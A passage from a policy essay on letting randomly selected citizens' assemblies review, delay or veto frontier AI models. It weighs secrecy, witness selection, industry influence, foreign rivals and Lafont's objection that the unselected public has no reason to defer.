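A review of a single model may depend on information that could help an attacker or a foreign state. Courts sometimes let jurors hear secret evidence, but a secret such as how to shut down a power grid would be harder to keep among 150 assembly members than among 12 jurors. The assembly could see a summary instead, while a few members with security clearance checked it against the original. The other members would then depend on those few, who might be less representative because people with foreign relatives or old convictions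 can find it hard to get clearance.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a global assembly. The US government is unlikely to show Chinese members the most dangerous abilities of an American model, and China is unlikely to show American members those of a Chinese one. A global assembly could still discuss what level of risk is acceptable, because that wouldn't require secret information.

### Who sets the question and picks the witnesses?

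An assembly that can discuss only safeguards cannot reject the model itself. A statute could prevent this by fixing the question in advance and allowing "no" as an answer. Guaranteeing fair evidence is harder. Frazier would have government and industry experts compile the training material for his council and a federal testing centre vet it. Government and industry both have a strong interest in the outcome, so critics with no connection to either would need a guaranteed place.

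In South Korea, each side in the nuclear dispute wrote its own chapter of the participants' book. The same rule would help with AI, although that debate has more than two sides. One expert may fear extinction, another may worry about jobs and regard talk of extinction as a distraction, and a third may want faster development. Even if organisers gave all three equal time, they would still have chosen which positions to include. Members should therefore be able to call their own witnesses, even though they may favour people who share their first impressions, a risk that critics saw in South Australia.

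Much of the assembly's evidence would come from the companies. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund and which would coordinate safety tests before release. They have modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That body answers to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the new authority does not answer to one. An assembly that relied on the authority's reports would need public inspectors to check them.

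Davies claims that participation makes governance more resistant to capture by special interests. There is good reason to expect this when citizens are chosen by lot, because they have no election campaigns to fund and most go back to their ordinary jobs afterwards. A company also cannot court them for years in advance, because it does not know who will be chosen.

Once members are drawn, however, a small panel is a tempting target. In the earlier example, a developer that expected 67 or 68 supporters among 150 members would need to win over only eight or nine more. It would have a great deal of money at stake. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel. Late selection, anonymity until the verdict and a secret ballot would make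 bribery harder, and the law could treat it like jury tampering. These measures would not stop a company from advertising to the whole country while the panel sat.

### Rivals who ignore the verdict

A national panel could not stop developers abroad, and fear of rivals already affects what companies promise. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

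This objection is weaker against a decision made in the United States than against one made almost anywhere else. The Korea Times reports that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. A US refusal would therefore cover most of the capacity, though a rival needs only a small part of the rest to train one dangerous model.

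A national panel could also give a conditional answer, such as that American companies should pause if China agrees to a pause that inspectors can check, and otherwise continue under strict limits. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. A conditional verdict from citizens would give the government evidence that the public would support a deal. In a stag hunt, that evidence would make the government's promise more believable to the other side, but in a prisoner's dilemma the verdict would achieve little without a treaty and penalties.

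### Why should everyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that even if an assembly is perfectly run, citizens who were not selected have no reason to defer to those who were. A panel resembles the public when it first meets, but its members then learn things and change their minds while the rest of the country does not. Better deliberation therefore makes the members' opinions less like those of the people they are supposed to represent.

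A woman who opposes a model that the panel approves did not choose the panel's members and can't dismiss them. She also can't assume that she would have agreed with the majority if she had taken part, since four in ten South Korean participants ended up on the losing side. She is being asked to show what Lafont calls "blind deference" to the panel.

Supporters of assemblies can reply that people often defer to others, as defendants do when they accept the verdict of a jury they did not choose. But a jury applies a law that elected politicians made, whereas a panel with a veto over frontier AI would in effect make the law. Supporters can also reply that the panel shows what the public would think if it knew more. That may be true, but it would give the panel only the public's hypothetical consent.

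Landemore has argued elsewhere that a lottery is itself democratic because everyone has the same chance of selection. For a panel of 150 drawn from nearly 270 million American adults, that chance is about 1 in 1.8 million, so the lottery treats people equally but gives almost none of them any influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to short-lived groups of this kind and too little to lasting publics. Parties, unions and campaign groups remain to defend or fight a panel's verdict after the panel has disbanded.

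Lafont argues against letting mini-publics decide for everyone else, but she supports using them to start a public debate or challenge a policy. Since 2010, panels of about 20 to 24 randomly selected voters in Oregon have studied some of the measures on the ballot and written a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. The electorate still decides each measure, and voters can use the findings or ignore them.

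A similar arrangement for frontier AI could let a panel delay a model but not forbid it. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills in this way for about a year. If a panel voted against a model, the developer might have to wait 90 days while Congress decided whether to let it go ahead. The panel would publish its reasons, and people who were not selected could press their representatives and hold them responsible for the vote. The law would need to say whether the model stayed on hold if Congress failed to vote in time, because otherwise the developer could again treat legislators' silence as permission.
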